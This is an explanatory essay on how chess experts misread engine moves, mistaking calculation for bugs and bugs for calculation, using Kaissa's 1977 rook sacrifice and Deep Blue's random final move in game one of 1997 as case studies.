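# When Experts Read Intent into Machine Errors: Evidence from Computer Chess

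## Why a machine's strange move is hard to read

A chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, will sometimes play a move that no strong human would have considered, and the people watching have to decide what it means. Strong players and programmers have mistaken a fault in the code for deep strategy, as with a random move by IBM's Deep Blue in a 1997 match. They have also mistaken deep calculation for a fault or, in the next game of that match, for the work of a hidden human. The question is how experts come to misread a machine, how often they do so, and what corrects their mistakes. People who evaluate AI agents now face the same question, usually with fewer ways to check the answer than chess offers.

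Chess notation names each square by a letter from a to h for its column and a number from 1 to 8 for its row, counting from White's side. A move gives the piece's letter (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, nothing for a pawn) and the square where the piece lands, with x for a capture, + for a check and # for checkmate. The number in front is the move number, and three dots after it mean Black is moving, so 51...Ra2 is Black's 51st move and puts a rook on a2.

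### How an engine chooses a move

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the scheme that classical engines follow. The program searches ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. The depth of this search is measured in plies, where a ply is a single move by one side. At the end of each line, the program gives the position a number, called the evaluation, which estimates who stands better and by how much, with positive numbers favouring White. The program then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White always plays for the highest number available and Black for the lowest.

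For most of computer chess history, people wrote the evaluation by hand. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give the 2016 evaluation formula for Stockfish, a leading free engine, as v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw. φ(s) is a list of features of the position s, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and w is a list of weights. The engine multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

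A small invented game tree shows how search depth changes the program's choice of move. Suppose the evaluation counts only material, with a pawn worth 1, a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Material is level, and White, to move, can either retreat a bishop or sacrifice it beside the black king.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score at two plies | Score at six plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop retreats | Black defends | 0 | 0 |
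| Bishop retreats | Black attacks a pawn | 0 | −1 |
| Bishop sacrifice | Black leaves the bishop alone | 0 | +2 |
| Bishop sacrifice | Black takes the bishop | −3 | +1 |

Black will pick the reply with the lower score, so at two plies the retreat is worth 0 and the sacrifice −3, and White retreats. At six plies the retreat is worth −1 and the sacrifice +1, so White gives up the bishop. In the last row, Black takes the bishop and White checks with a rook. Black has two legal replies, and one of them allows checkmate, so the king steps the other way and exposes the queen behind it. The rook takes the queen (−3 + 9 = +6), and Black recaptures the rook (+6 − 5 = +1). A spectator who stops counting at Black's first capture will call the sacrifice a blunder, and the engine's score also makes it look like one until the search reaches the fifth ply.

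Real engines repeat the search one ply deeper at a time, but they can't examine every line. Stockfish's developers estimate that a full search would get no deeper than about eight to ten plies, even at millions of positions a second. So the engine prunes lines that look poor and extends others, such as those with checks. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per ply, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. This selective search can overlook a short checkmate that a full search would have found.

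Wherever a search stops, it can also miss what comes next. University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* describes the traps an engine falls into because the harm lies just past the last ply it searches. The usual remedy, quiescence search, extends each line until no captures or similarly disruptive moves are pending. With it, an engine searching four plies would find the bishop sacrifice above, since only the two captures remain.

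The engine writes a log while it searches. In a sample from lucidar.me's *How to use Stockfish in command line*, the entry for depth 10 gives a score of 28 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), a count of 977 positions, and a string of eleven plies (single moves by either side) that starts e2e4 e7e5 g1f3. Each move is written as the square the piece leaves followed by the square it goes to. The string is the principal variation, the line of play the engine currently expects. It is the closest thing in the log to a reason, and the engine prefers the first move because of the score at the end of this line.

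Programmers use the principal variation, the line of play a program expects, to find faults. Murray Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue's evaluation, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that a weird move might appear in that line for one round of the search and then vanish. The team still treated it as a sign that something was wrong and tracked down the problem.

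### Engines that learn their own evaluation

Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero without handwritten features. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a later paper on chess with altered rules, compares the move probabilities to a "first glance" at the board. These probabilities determine which moves the search explores first. The search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves with a high probability, a high value and few visits so far, and normally selects the move it has visited most.

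The network starts from random settings and learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts it to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

in which z is the actual result, p the network's move probabilities, π the probabilities that came out of the search, and θ the network's settings. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The middle term pulls the network's first glance towards what the search concluded, and the last keeps the settings from growing too large. This was enough for AlphaZero to go through 100 games against Stockfish without a loss, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

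The game result z does not include the margin of victory. Suppose a position offers two moves. The first wins a queen and leads to a win 90% of the time and a draw otherwise, so its value is 0.90. The second keeps a single extra pawn and leads to a win 96% of the time and a draw otherwise, so its value is 0.96. A program with this objective should choose the second move. That looks careless to a human who counts pieces, and a spectator who doesn't know the objective will have to invent some other explanation.

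The two designs have since become less distinct. The Stockfish developers removed the handwritten evaluation in 2024, and the engine now uses neural networks inside a classical search. A Stockfish score of +1.00 once meant an advantage of one pawn, but it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Moves are also harder to explain without the handwritten evaluation, because a programmer could look up which of its features raised a score, and a network's score has no such breakdown.

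### Tablebases and other referees

All of these scores are estimates. For positions with few pieces, exact results are available from an endgame tablebase, a database that holds the result of every position it covers. Its makers work backwards from every checkmate. They find the positions from which a player can checkmate on the next move, then the positions that lead to these whatever the defender does, and continue until they find no more. The remaining positions are draws.

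Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, including kings. *Op1*, which Lichess made available with endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky, adds eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. These are only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practice. *Op1* settles a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, where 66...Bh1, a bishop move into the corner, was the only way to draw. Analysts had taken about thirty years to establish that convincingly. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points to a position that takes 584 moves to win (ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move), and a commentator would struggle to explain the purpose of most of those moves.

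Checking a machine's move requires a source of truth that does not depend on the expert's opinion, such as a tablebase or a stronger engine. Outside chess, a formal proof checker can serve the same purpose. Human judgement is no longer sufficient, as the Stockfish developers describe their engine as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

Engines are less reliable than tablebases for checking a move, though. In a position from ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, a strong engine took a minute on a modern laptop to choose 51...Ra2, Black's only winning move, and even then it scored Black as only slightly better. Anyone who consulted the score alone would have concluded that Black had no win.

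### Well-founded moves, quirks and bugs

A strange move can have three causes. It may be well founded, because the search found something real that the observer missed. It may be a quirk, which is odd behaviour that follows correctly from what people built or trained the program to maximise. Or it may come from a bug, a fault that makes the program do something its own method would not have chosen. Giving up the queen for a surer win and walking into a trap just past the search horizon are both quirks, since the program runs exactly as written in both cases.

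The board does not show how the machine chose its move. The bishop sacrifice in the tree above could come from a correct six-ply search, a weight that overvalues attacks on the king, or a broken routine that returned a legal move at random. In each case, the opponent would face the same move and the same position.

Bugs make the sorting harder still, because they do not reliably produce bad chess. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that the team could find "the most horrendous errors you can imagine" in the code of a program that had been playing reasonably, because the search went on optimising material and the other factors that still worked. Even very strong engines have bugs. Stockfish 18, from 2026, fixed a rare one involving repeated positions, pins and the special pawn capture called *en passant*.

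Campbell also recalled that the team was many times upset by a move, assumed a bug, investigated at length, and found that every alternative lost or made the position much worse. He explained that human players have "censors" which reject senseless-looking moves before any conscious thought. These censors work very well almost all the time but have small gaps, and a program that searches broadly will find moves in those gaps. By the end, Campbell held, a strange move from a debugged program was almost always a good one. This claim is a developer's recollection with no count to support it, and it depends on the program having been debugged.

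So an expert can go wrong in two ways, over-reading and under-reading.

| | Expert takes the move for strategy or intent | Expert takes the move for a bug or blunder |
|---|---|---|
| **The move was well founded** | Correct | Under-reading |
| **The move came from a bug or quirk** | Over-reading | Correct for a bug, half right for a quirk |

The bottom right cell needs a qualification because someone who calls a quirk a bug is right that there is no deep plan behind it, but will then look for broken code that doesn't exist.

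### Predicting a machine by its goals or by its design

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to distinguish ways of predicting what a system will do. From the design stance, one predicts the move by following the program's instructions. From the physical stance, one works from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, though it would be hopelessly laborious to predict a computer's move this way. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex to predict from either stance, even for their designers.

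The remaining option is to treat the machine as an intelligent opponent. A player assumes that it has certain information and the goal of winning, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He claimed only that it works for prediction when no other method is manageable, not that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The stance assumes that the machine is functioning as designed and that the design is optimal.

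A malfunction breaks the first assumption. Imagine that the bishop sacrifice came from the broken routine. The opponent, reasoning from goals, asks what the machine is after, and there is no answer, because no combination of information and goals produced the move. Thinking harder about the machine's aims only yields more elaborate aims. To get any further the opponent has to ask how the program goes from a position to a move, and at which step it went wrong, and that is the design stance. (If the fault is in a chip or a cable, even the design won't help. Dennett reserved the prediction of breakdowns for the physical stance. A programming error is different, since anyone who follows the program as actually written, error included, will arrive at the strange move.)

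Dennett observed that when we predict someone's behavior by assuming they are rational and the prediction fails, we first revise our view of what they know or want, and only then question their rationality. This is usually sensible with other people, but with a faulty chess machine it leads us to take a random move as evidence of a plan too deep for us to see.

Under-reading comes from another weakness that Dennett noted. People can predict the machine's move only as well as they can find the best move themselves, and the computer may be better at this than they are. When the machine's move differs from the expert's, an expert who trusts their own chess will conclude that the machine's design has failed.

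Dennett matched each stance to a role. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the person who redesigns the program takes the design stance, and whoever repairs it takes the physical stance. People in these roles also have different evidence. Campbell's team could go back to the program and reconstruct the logic of a move they had attributed to a bug, while a player at the board sees only the move and has limited time to interpret it.

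## Kaissa's rook sacrifice in Toronto, 1977: a calculation taken for a bug

In an early case of under-reading, experts at the second World Computer Chess Championship in Toronto took a calculated move for a fault. Game AI Forum's *2nd World Computer Chess Championship* dates the first round to 7 August 1977. Kaissa, the Soviet program that had won the first championship in 1974, played Black against Duchess, a program from Duke University. Peter Jennings, who covered the event for Byte magazine (1978), wrote that people expected Kaissa to win easily because Duchess ranked only ninth among the sixteen entrants.

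The audience was large and knowledgeable about chess. The Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977* quotes the commentator, International Master David Levy, telling the crowd that it was about twice the size of any that watched the US Open, and that most of them were probably there for a good laugh. Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world champion, attended, as did Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who had written a chess program.

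After 25 moves, Levy thought Duchess had only a marginal advantage. Kaissa then played 26...Qf5, a queen move that seemed unimportant. Four moves later the queen had hardly any squares left. Kaissa gave up a pawn, and on move 32 it moved its rook from d8 to d6, leaving the black king on g8 alone on its back row. The programs exchanged a pair of rooks, and Duchess played 34.Qa8+, a check along the back row.

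Black had four legal replies. The scores below count material as in the earlier example, and White was a pawn ahead before the check.

| Black's reply | White's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34...Kg7 (king steps away) | 35.Qf8+ | Checkmate by move 39 |
| 34...Qb8 (queen blocks) | 35.Qxb8+ | Black loses the queen: +10 |
| 34...Qd8 (queen blocks) | 35.Qxd8+ | Black loses the queen: +10 |
| 34...Re8 (rook blocks) | 35.Qxe8+ | Black loses the rook: +6 |

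Kaissa played 34...Re8, and Duchess took the rook without losing anything in return. In the usual account, some 500 spectators were watching, and the masters among them, including Botvinnik, concluded that the program had a bug. Moving the king instead looked safe and would have lost no material.

### The mate that the masters missed

The refutation of 34...Kg7 starts with 35.Qf8+. The white queen moves along the back row to a square beside the king, where no other white piece protects it. The king must take the queen, because Black has no other legal move. The black queen on d6 would normally guard f8 along the diagonal, but Kaissa's own rook on e7 blocks it.

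White, now down a queen for a pawn, plays 36.Bh6+, checking the king on f8 along the diagonal through g7. White's other bishop, on b5, covers the escape square e8, so Black can only retreat the king to g8 or block with a bishop on g7. White answers either move with 37.Rc8+, bringing the rook up an open column to the back row. The king has no escape square. Black can block with the queen on d8 or the rook on e8, but White's rook captures the blocking piece and gives checkmate by move 39 at the latest.

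The rook sacrifice prevents all this by clearing e7. After White takes the rook on e8, the black queen covers f8, and White would simply lose the queen by moving it there. So 34...Re8 was the least damaging of Black's four replies, and minimax selects it.

### Why strong players passed over it

A master doesn't look at every legal move. Putting an unprotected queen next to the enemy king is nearly always a blunder, and a player who considered such moves would have little time left for the good ones. A master would therefore filter out 35.Qf8+ without consciously considering it. To a player who has missed that move, 34...Kg7 looks fine and the rook sacrifice looks insane.

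A program that generates every legal move will generate 35.Qf8+, but it can still make the masters' mistake. After the king takes the queen, White's material count is −8, and it stays there through the next two checks. A search that stopped at any of these points would reject the queen sacrifice, just as a human would. But every white move in the line is a check, so Black never has more than two legal replies. White's correct moves and all the replies to them produce only 21 positions, which is very little work for a program that searches checks more deeply than quiet moves.

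Kaissa had missed the danger on move 32, when it moved its rook to d6. According to Byte, the program had ruled out Qa8 as an important threat and so had not fully analysed what came after. The checkmate was then fourteen plies away, counting the rook move. By move 34 it was ten plies away, and the search found it.

The masters also had good reason to suspect a bug, since programs at Toronto failed frequently and bugs often did explain their bizarre moves. On the same first day, one program lost on time because its programmer had added a message announcing each possible mate, "just for fun", and nobody could enter the opponent's move while it printed pages of them. Another program had a fault that was nearly ten years old. Its programmer had never found the cause and had instead written a routine that skipped the failing analysis and restarted the program. In the fourth round, that routine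 ran 800,000 times.

Hostility to computers also doesn't explain why Botvinnik took the move for a malfunction. He expected a great deal from machines. He was working on his own chess program, and he told the reporter for Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* that man gets tired and is limited, whereas "Computer not tired, has great memory, is very fast."

### How the programmers recovered the reason

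Kaissa's programmers settled the question by tracing the program's response to 34...Kg7, the move everyone had expected. Kaissa produced the queen sacrifice and the mate. Retellings differ on when and exactly how the programmers did this, but not on the result.

The test was necessary because the principal variation starts from the move that the program has chosen. A line beginning 34...Re8 35.Qxe8+ Kg7 would show a puzzled programmer only that Kaissa would lose a rook, which was already obvious. The reason for the sacrifice was the refutation of a different move, which Kaissa had rejected, and forcing the program to play that move reveals the refutation.

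Accepting the result also didn't require trusting Kaissa. A faulty search could have printed a faulty line, but a person can check a forced mate by hand, going through Black's legal replies at each step and confirming that none escapes. The masters could verify 35.Qf8+ within minutes of seeing it, even though they could not find it on their own. Few moves that engines play today can be checked this cleanly, since most rest on small differences in evaluation and don't end in mate.

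### What the magazines meant by a bug

Two contemporary reports blame Kaissa's defeat on a bug and seem at first to repeat the masters' mistake. *Sports Illustrated* reported on 22 August 1977, about two weeks after the game, that the Soviet team lost the match because it had failed to discover a bug. Jennings's article, published in January 1978, has the heading "Where KAISSA Founders on a Bug and CHESS 4.6 Conquers All" (Chess 4.6, from Northwestern University, won the tournament).

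Jennings's article blames a bug for the queen move 26...Qf5, not for the rook sacrifice eight moves later. It calls the sacrifice necessary to prevent immediate loss and prints the mate after 34...Kg7 beside the game score. So by January 1978, any reader of the magazine who read past the article's title could find the correct explanation of 34...Re8.

*Sports Illustrated* does not name a move or mention the rook. The bug it describes could be the one behind 26...Qf5, and nothing in the article connects it with 34...Re8. But the two reports disagree about when the bug got into the program. Jennings writes that the programmers introduced it in last-minute changes on the evening before the tournament, and that people learned of it the day after the game. *Sports Illustrated* reports that they reprogrammed Kaissa "a few weeks before". The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Donskoy Mikhail Vladimirovich*,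 a biography of one of Kaissa's programmers, says that the whole team moved to a different institute in July 1977. That makes a busy few weeks plausible, but it is not evidence of any change to the program. The two accounts could both be true if the team rewrote parts of Kaissa in July and adjusted it again in Toronto.

Neither magazine records the masters' verdict on the rook move or how long they held it. The two articles do show that there was probably a real bug in the same game. Jennings writes that a bug "apparently" caused 26...Qf5, but he does not describe the faulty code. If he was right, the audience was correct that Kaissa had a bug but wrong to blame it for the rook move, which came from a part of the program that worked. The move the bug did cause had seemed insignificant. The programmers may have found both explanations in the same session, since looking for the cause of a strange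 move can turn up other faults.

The article contradicts the masters' mistaken view, but its headline is easy to misuse. Someone who knows the story of the rook and sees only the title in a bibliography would naturally connect the two and conclude that the magazine repeated the masters' error five months later.

### Whether the sacrifice was the better practical choice

Kaissa still lost, about fourteen moves after the sacrifice. Jennings thought a win for Black was almost impossible once the rook was gone. Perhaps Kaissa should have moved its king in case Duchess missed the mate, as a human player in a bad position might.

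Minimax rules this out, because it assumes that the opponent always finds the best move. Suppose instead that Duchess would find the mate with probability p. Let a be Black's expected score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) if Duchess misses it, and r the expected score after giving up the rook. The king move is then the better choice when

(1 − p)a > r, or p < 1 − r/a.

In an example with invented values, Black, a pawn down with an awkward position, has an expected score of 0.35 after surviving and 0.02 after losing a rook. The threshold is then 1 − 0.02/0.35, or about 0.94. With these values, Kaissa should have gambled unless Duchess was at least 94% likely to find the mate.

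How likely that was depends on how far Duchess could search, and the sources give very different figures. The table in Byte lists 1,200 positions per move for Duchess and 90,000 for Kaissa. Duke Magazine's *The Original AI at Duke* reports that Duchess examined about 1,000 boards per move in 1974 and 100,000 after a complete overhaul in 1977. Eric Jensen, a graduate student, helped with that overhaul, and Jennings lists him as an author of the Toronto entry, so the new version probably played there. MobyGames' *Duchess* (2019), a less authoritative source, gives roughly 200,000 positions in three minutes. Byte's 1,200 may be a rate per second under the wrong heading, since at that rate Duchess would examine 216,000 positions in three minutes, the average time for a move under the tournament's rules.

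A search that treated all moves alike would not have found the mate even with 100,000 positions. With Jennings's average of 42 legal moves, looking at everything three plies ahead takes about 74,000 positions, and the standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the result at best doubles that depth. After 34...Kg7, with Duchess to move, checkmate was nine plies away against the longest defence. Kaissa had the same limitation with its 90,000 positions but still found the mate, presumably by following checks beyond its normal depth. If Duchess did that too, it would very likely have played 35.Qf8+. Its choice of 34.Qa8+ is weak evidence that it had already found the combination, since that move sets it up, though programs of the period also gave many pointless checks.

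The gamble was probably the better practical choice, since 94% is a lot of confidence to place in a 1977 program's handling of a queen sacrifice. But the masters made a different criticism. They thought Kaissa had given up a rook for no reason, when it had done so to avoid a forced mate. If the move was a practical mistake, the cause was minimax's assumption of a perfect opponent, which makes the sacrifice at worst a quirk that debugging would not have changed.

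## Deep Blue's random last move in game one, 1997

According to the statistician Nate Silver, Garry Kasparov mistook a bug for a calculation, the reverse of the mistake the masters in Toronto had made twenty years earlier. Silver tells the story of the 1997 match in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a book on prediction, drawing on an interview with Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team, and journalists have often retold it. He claims that Deep Blue played a random move at the end of the first game, that Kasparov's team read deep calculation into that move, and that the misreading damaged Kasparov's play afterwards. The evidence is good for the random move, weaker for the misreading, and poor for the damage.

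Kasparov, then world champion, had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, and most experts expected another comfortable win in the six-game rematch in New York. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that IBM had doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions a second.

### Why the rook move lost at once

Kasparov had White in game one, on 3 May 1997. He pushed a pawn with 44.f6, which left these pieces on the board, with Black to move:

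| | King | Rooks | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White (Kasparov)** | f2 | g4 | c3 | a3, b4, c2, f6, g6 |
| **Black (Deep Blue)** | h6 | d5, e8 | none | a4, b5, c6, e4 |

Black is a point ahead on material, 14 to 13, but is losing. White's pawns on f6 and g6 are side by side, two steps from the last row, where a pawn becomes a queen. Black's king is next to the g-pawn but can't take it, because White's rook on g4 guards it.

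The way to hold out was 44...Rf5+, which moves the rook from d5 to check the white king, so White has to answer the check before pushing either pawn. Frederic Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprinted grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 notes on this position. Nunn's preferred answer is 45.Ke3. White then gives up the bishop, makes a new queen on move 53, and is still escaping checks on move 58, by which time Black has given twelve. White could also go wrong by moving the king to g3 and then h4, which in another of Nunn's lines lets Black threaten checkmate with a rook on h5.

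Deep Blue instead played 44...Rd1, moving the same rook to the far end of its column, where it neither gave check nor hindered the pawns. Kasparov replied 45.g7, threatening 46.f7, which would attack the rook on e8 and put both pawns one step from becoming queens. Black could stop one of them but not both, and the IBM team resigned.

### A fault in the timing code

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in *Behind Deep Blue* (2002) that a bug made the program play the losing move instead of 44...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game. Posters in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quoted the passages to the chess programmer Robert Hyatt.

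The team had met this bug before. In a training match against the American grandmaster Larry Christiansen, Deep Blue Jr, a smaller version of the machine, reached a promising position and then gave away a pawn "for no apparent chess reason". Hsu traced this to a bug that made the program play a random move, and connected it with the program's handling of time control. The bug had "haunted us for over a month" by game one. Joseph Hoane, another member of the team, worked late that night and fixed it.

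Campbell described the same event on American public radio, in an interview for Stephanie Foo's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). He recalled that the machine was working on the move that would hold out longest, but "at the last second, it switched to a completely different move".

These two accounts are compatible. When the clock code stops the search, the engine should play the best move it has found, but if that code fails, the program can play a move unrelated to the search. Black had 25 legal moves after 44.f6, and most would have looked as strange as 44...Rd1.

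A fault like this is hard to catch because it may not recur when the programmers repeat the position. Deep Blue spread its search over many processors. After the 1996 match, Hsu explained in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the same program on the same hardware in the same position "might behave differently" when started again. Campbell added that any of the machine's moves was hard to explain because each came from a search of about 20 billion moves, and Hsu said the team could see only one line of them.

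Popular versions of the story describe a different mechanism. They include Klint Finley's (2012) article for Wired, TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?*, and *Kasparov vs IBM* (2014), a summary of a short documentary by Silver's website FiveThirtyEight.

| Account | Why Deep Blue played the move | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | A time-control fault replaced 44...Rf5 with a random move | Bug |
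| Campbell, on the radio | A bug switched it to a different move at the last second | Bug |
| Finley | It was unable to select a move and picked one at random | Unclear |
| TIME | It had too many options and no clear preference | Quirk |
| *Kasparov vs IBM* | It was stuck in a loop, and IBM had programmed it to make a "safe legal move" | Bug, then a deliberate fallback |

The last two would mean that IBM had planned for the random move. That is hard to believe, because an engine that deepens its search step by step can always fall back on the best move from the last depth it completed, which is much better than a random one. When Silver's story came out, Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, called it nonsense and asked who would program a chess engine to choose a random move. Another poster, syzygy, replied that nobody needed to have written such a routine, because a bug could have made the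 choice of move essentially random.

After other posters quoted Hsu's pages, Hyatt accepted that Deep Blue had the bug and that he had been wrong. He had read the book more than ten years earlier, and had even proofread the manuscript for Hsu, but had forgotten the passage.

A remark attributed to Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, is hard to reconcile with the last-second switch. Benjamin joined the comments under Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), where another reader quotes him as writing that the machine's logs show every move it played as the principal variation just before it played it. If this is literally true of 44...Rd1, the fault must have affected the log as well as the move played. However, Benjamin was answering people who suspected cheating in game two, and may not have had the last move of game one in mind.

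The evidence for the bug is about as strong as it can be for an unrecorded software fault. Two of the machine's designers describe it, one of them ten years before Silver offered a theory that depended on it, and they can point to an earlier game with the same symptom. But the evidence is weaker because everyone who vouches for the bug worked for IBM.

### What Kasparov's team made of the move

Silver reports that Kasparov kept thinking about the move, and Andrew Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* (2015) retells the evening from Silver's book. Kasparov wondered whether Deep Blue had seen that the game was lost and thrown it to confuse him, or was luring him into overconfidence. With the help of his own chess computer, he settled on a third explanation, that the machine had looked far enough ahead to know that the natural move also lost. All three explanations give the machine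 a purpose, as Dennett's intentional stance would lead one to expect, and none involves a fault.

The third idea isn't silly. 44...Rf5+ does lose, and a player who spent an evening with an engine would have found that out. The doubtful part is that Deep Blue had found it out in the time it had for one move. *Computers and Predictions* (2017) quotes Silver's line that Kasparov believed the computer "could think twenty moves ahead", which is 40 plies. At 200 million positions a second and the usual three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions. Suppose each side has about 25 legal moves. Ideal pruning reduces this to the equivalent of √25 = 5 moves per ply, and

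5¹⁵ ≈ 30 billion,

so a search that treated all moves alike would get about 15 plies deep, or between seven and eight moves. It could go well beyond this along lines made up mostly of checks, as Kaissa's search did in 1977, and Nunn's main line has plenty of checks. So Deep Blue might have seen a good part of the defeat, but hardly everything that could happen in twenty moves.

Even perfect foresight would not have explained the move. Programmers normally score an early checkmate as worse than a late one, rather than scoring all losses equally, so that their engine holds out and gives the opponent a chance to err. Campbell's description of the move that Deep Blue was about to play is consistent with this practice. If Deep Blue had calculated both lines to the end, it should have chosen the longer one.

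The evidence that Kasparov's team reasoned this way is weaker than the evidence for the bug. Campbell, who was on the other side of the match, told Foo he had heard that the team stayed up that night analysing the logic of the move. Finley quotes Campbell as telling Silver that Kasparov took the "counter intuitive play" for "a sign of superior intelligence". Boyd and *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, both give the same words as Silver's own argument. If they are right, Finley presented Silver's inference as testimony from Campbell.

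That page on Kasparov's site is no evidence of what he thought in 1997, although it describes him as puzzled by the move and attributing it to superior intelligence. Someone evidently copied the text from an online encyclopedia, since it still has a "citation needed" tag and pointers to a "main article". It introduces the bug with "allegedly" and refers to Silver for the rest.

Friedel is a better witness, because he was Kasparov's computer adviser during the match. Nunn's 1997 notes cite a piece by "Frederic" for an analysis of 44...Rf5+, so Friedel had evidently studied the alternative within months of the game. When the documentary came out in 2014, he reported its claim that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good" without confirming or denying it, printed Nunn's analysis, and told readers to judge for themselves.

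Hyatt also provides some indirect support. According to syzygy, he still doubted that there had been a bug and argued that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue saw, which would have required an incredibly deep search. This report has only syzygy's description of the argument, and the two were quarrelling, but Hyatt quoted the description in full in his next post and did not dispute it. Hyatt, an experienced engine author with fifteen years of hindsight and much faster hardware, thus seems to have explained the random move in the same flattering way that Silver says Kasparov did. As syzygy pointed out, this makes it easier to believe that Kasparov's team got a false impression too.

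The team probably did consider this mistaken explanation that night, at least as one of several ideas. The claim about the later games depends on how firmly Kasparov believed it, which is a separate question.

### Whether it affected the later games

Silver connects the random move to Kasparov's resignation in game two the next day, in a position he could have drawn. On this account, a player who believes the machine sees twenty moves ahead will not look for a mistake in its calculations. Campbell similarly suggested to Foo that Kasparov overlooked the draw because he was overestimating Deep Blue, but added, "I don't know if this is true or not."

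Kasparov would not speak to Foo himself, but authorised his longtime aide Mig Greengard to answer for him. Greengard reported that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him or his subsequent play. This denial is secondhand and came seventeen years after the event, and Kasparov would have had reason not to want to admit being fooled by a bug. It also leaves open whether his team analysed the move.

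Greengard attributed Kasparov's overestimate of the machine to game two, where Deep Blue declined a trap that computers normally fell for and played a very strong move instead. After that, he told Foo, "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt", and Kasparov assumed that it would never have allowed a draw. This explains the resignation as well as Silver's theory does, without relying on game one.

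The reports from 1997 support Greengard. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov coming down to the auditorium after game one to enjoy the applause. They thought Deep Blue's play had exactly matched his expectations, and they do not mention 44...Rd1. The Independent's *Chess* column (1997) includes the move in the game score without comment. Kasparov could still have had a troubled night, since he met the audience before any late analysis could have started. Hyatt recalled that Kasparov was "all grin" after game one and that the grin was gone after game two.

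Kasparov's own words soon after the match also fit badly with Silver's theory. He called game two the decisive one, and wrote that Deep Blue's foresight in it went "well beyond our wildest expectations". That is a strange thing to write for someone who had concluded the night before that the machine could see twenty moves ahead. He also suggested that humans might have been making the moves in game two, which means that he thought the machine was not capable of them. (A defender of Silver could answer that counting out a long forced line is different from judging a position, and that Kasparov might have credited Deep Blue with the former while doubting the latter. But then the random move explains only his failure to look for the draw, and not his distress about the rest of the game.)

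Claims that the move affected the whole match are weaker still. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) repeats the suggestion that Kasparov was so shaken that he played too cautiously from then on. He did play passively in game two, but Schaeffer and Plaat explain that closed positions were part of his plan for beating computers. He sacrificed pawns in games three and four, and missed at least one win in game four. He lost game six after a known opening blunder on his seventh move. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had probably played two moves in the wrong order. Hyatt thought so too, and considered it "really a stretch" to trace this back to a strange move in game one.

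Hyatt dismissed the connection as "idle speculation" and complained that he had never seen so much excuse-making for a loss, most of it not from Kasparov. His opponent in the thread, syzygy, wrote that it was silly to blame the bug for the defeat, but that it could have been one of several factors that happened to work against Kasparov. The evidence supports no stronger claim than syzygy's, because game two gave Kasparov ample reason to overrate the machine and nobody can now tell what one odd move the day before may have added.

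### How reporters merged two games

Much of the story's popularity comes from a mix-up. Finley wrote that Kasparov and other masters blamed the defeat on a single move, and that accounts differ on whether it came at the end of game one or early in game two. He illustrated it with grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's 2001 remark to Wired about an "incredibly refined move" that sent Kasparov "into a tizzy", then reported that a bug had caused the move.

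Seirawan cannot have meant 44...Rd1, because he praised the move for "defending while ahead" and Deep Blue was about to resign game one. Finley also calls the move a sacrifice, but 44...Rd1 gives up no piece. Albert Silver (not Nate Silver) correctly links the quotation to the game-two move that led Kasparov to accuse IBM of cheating.

TIME, citing Wired, took the mistake further. It reported that the move Kasparov found so un-machine-like that he was sure IBM had cheated may itself have been the glitch. This links the accusation from game two to the bug from game one, even though Hoane had fixed the bug the night before game two.

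Deep Blue's 44th move was memorable in both of the first two games, which adds to the confusion. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) says that the film hinges on "the 44th move of the second game", but Friedel's description shows that the film discusses the 44th move of game one before turning to game two. In game two, Deep Blue played 44.Kf1, a king move that Nunn marks as a mistake and that gave Kasparov his chance to draw. Someone who looked up the wrong game would therefore find a real error by Deep Blue at move 44, and might not check further.

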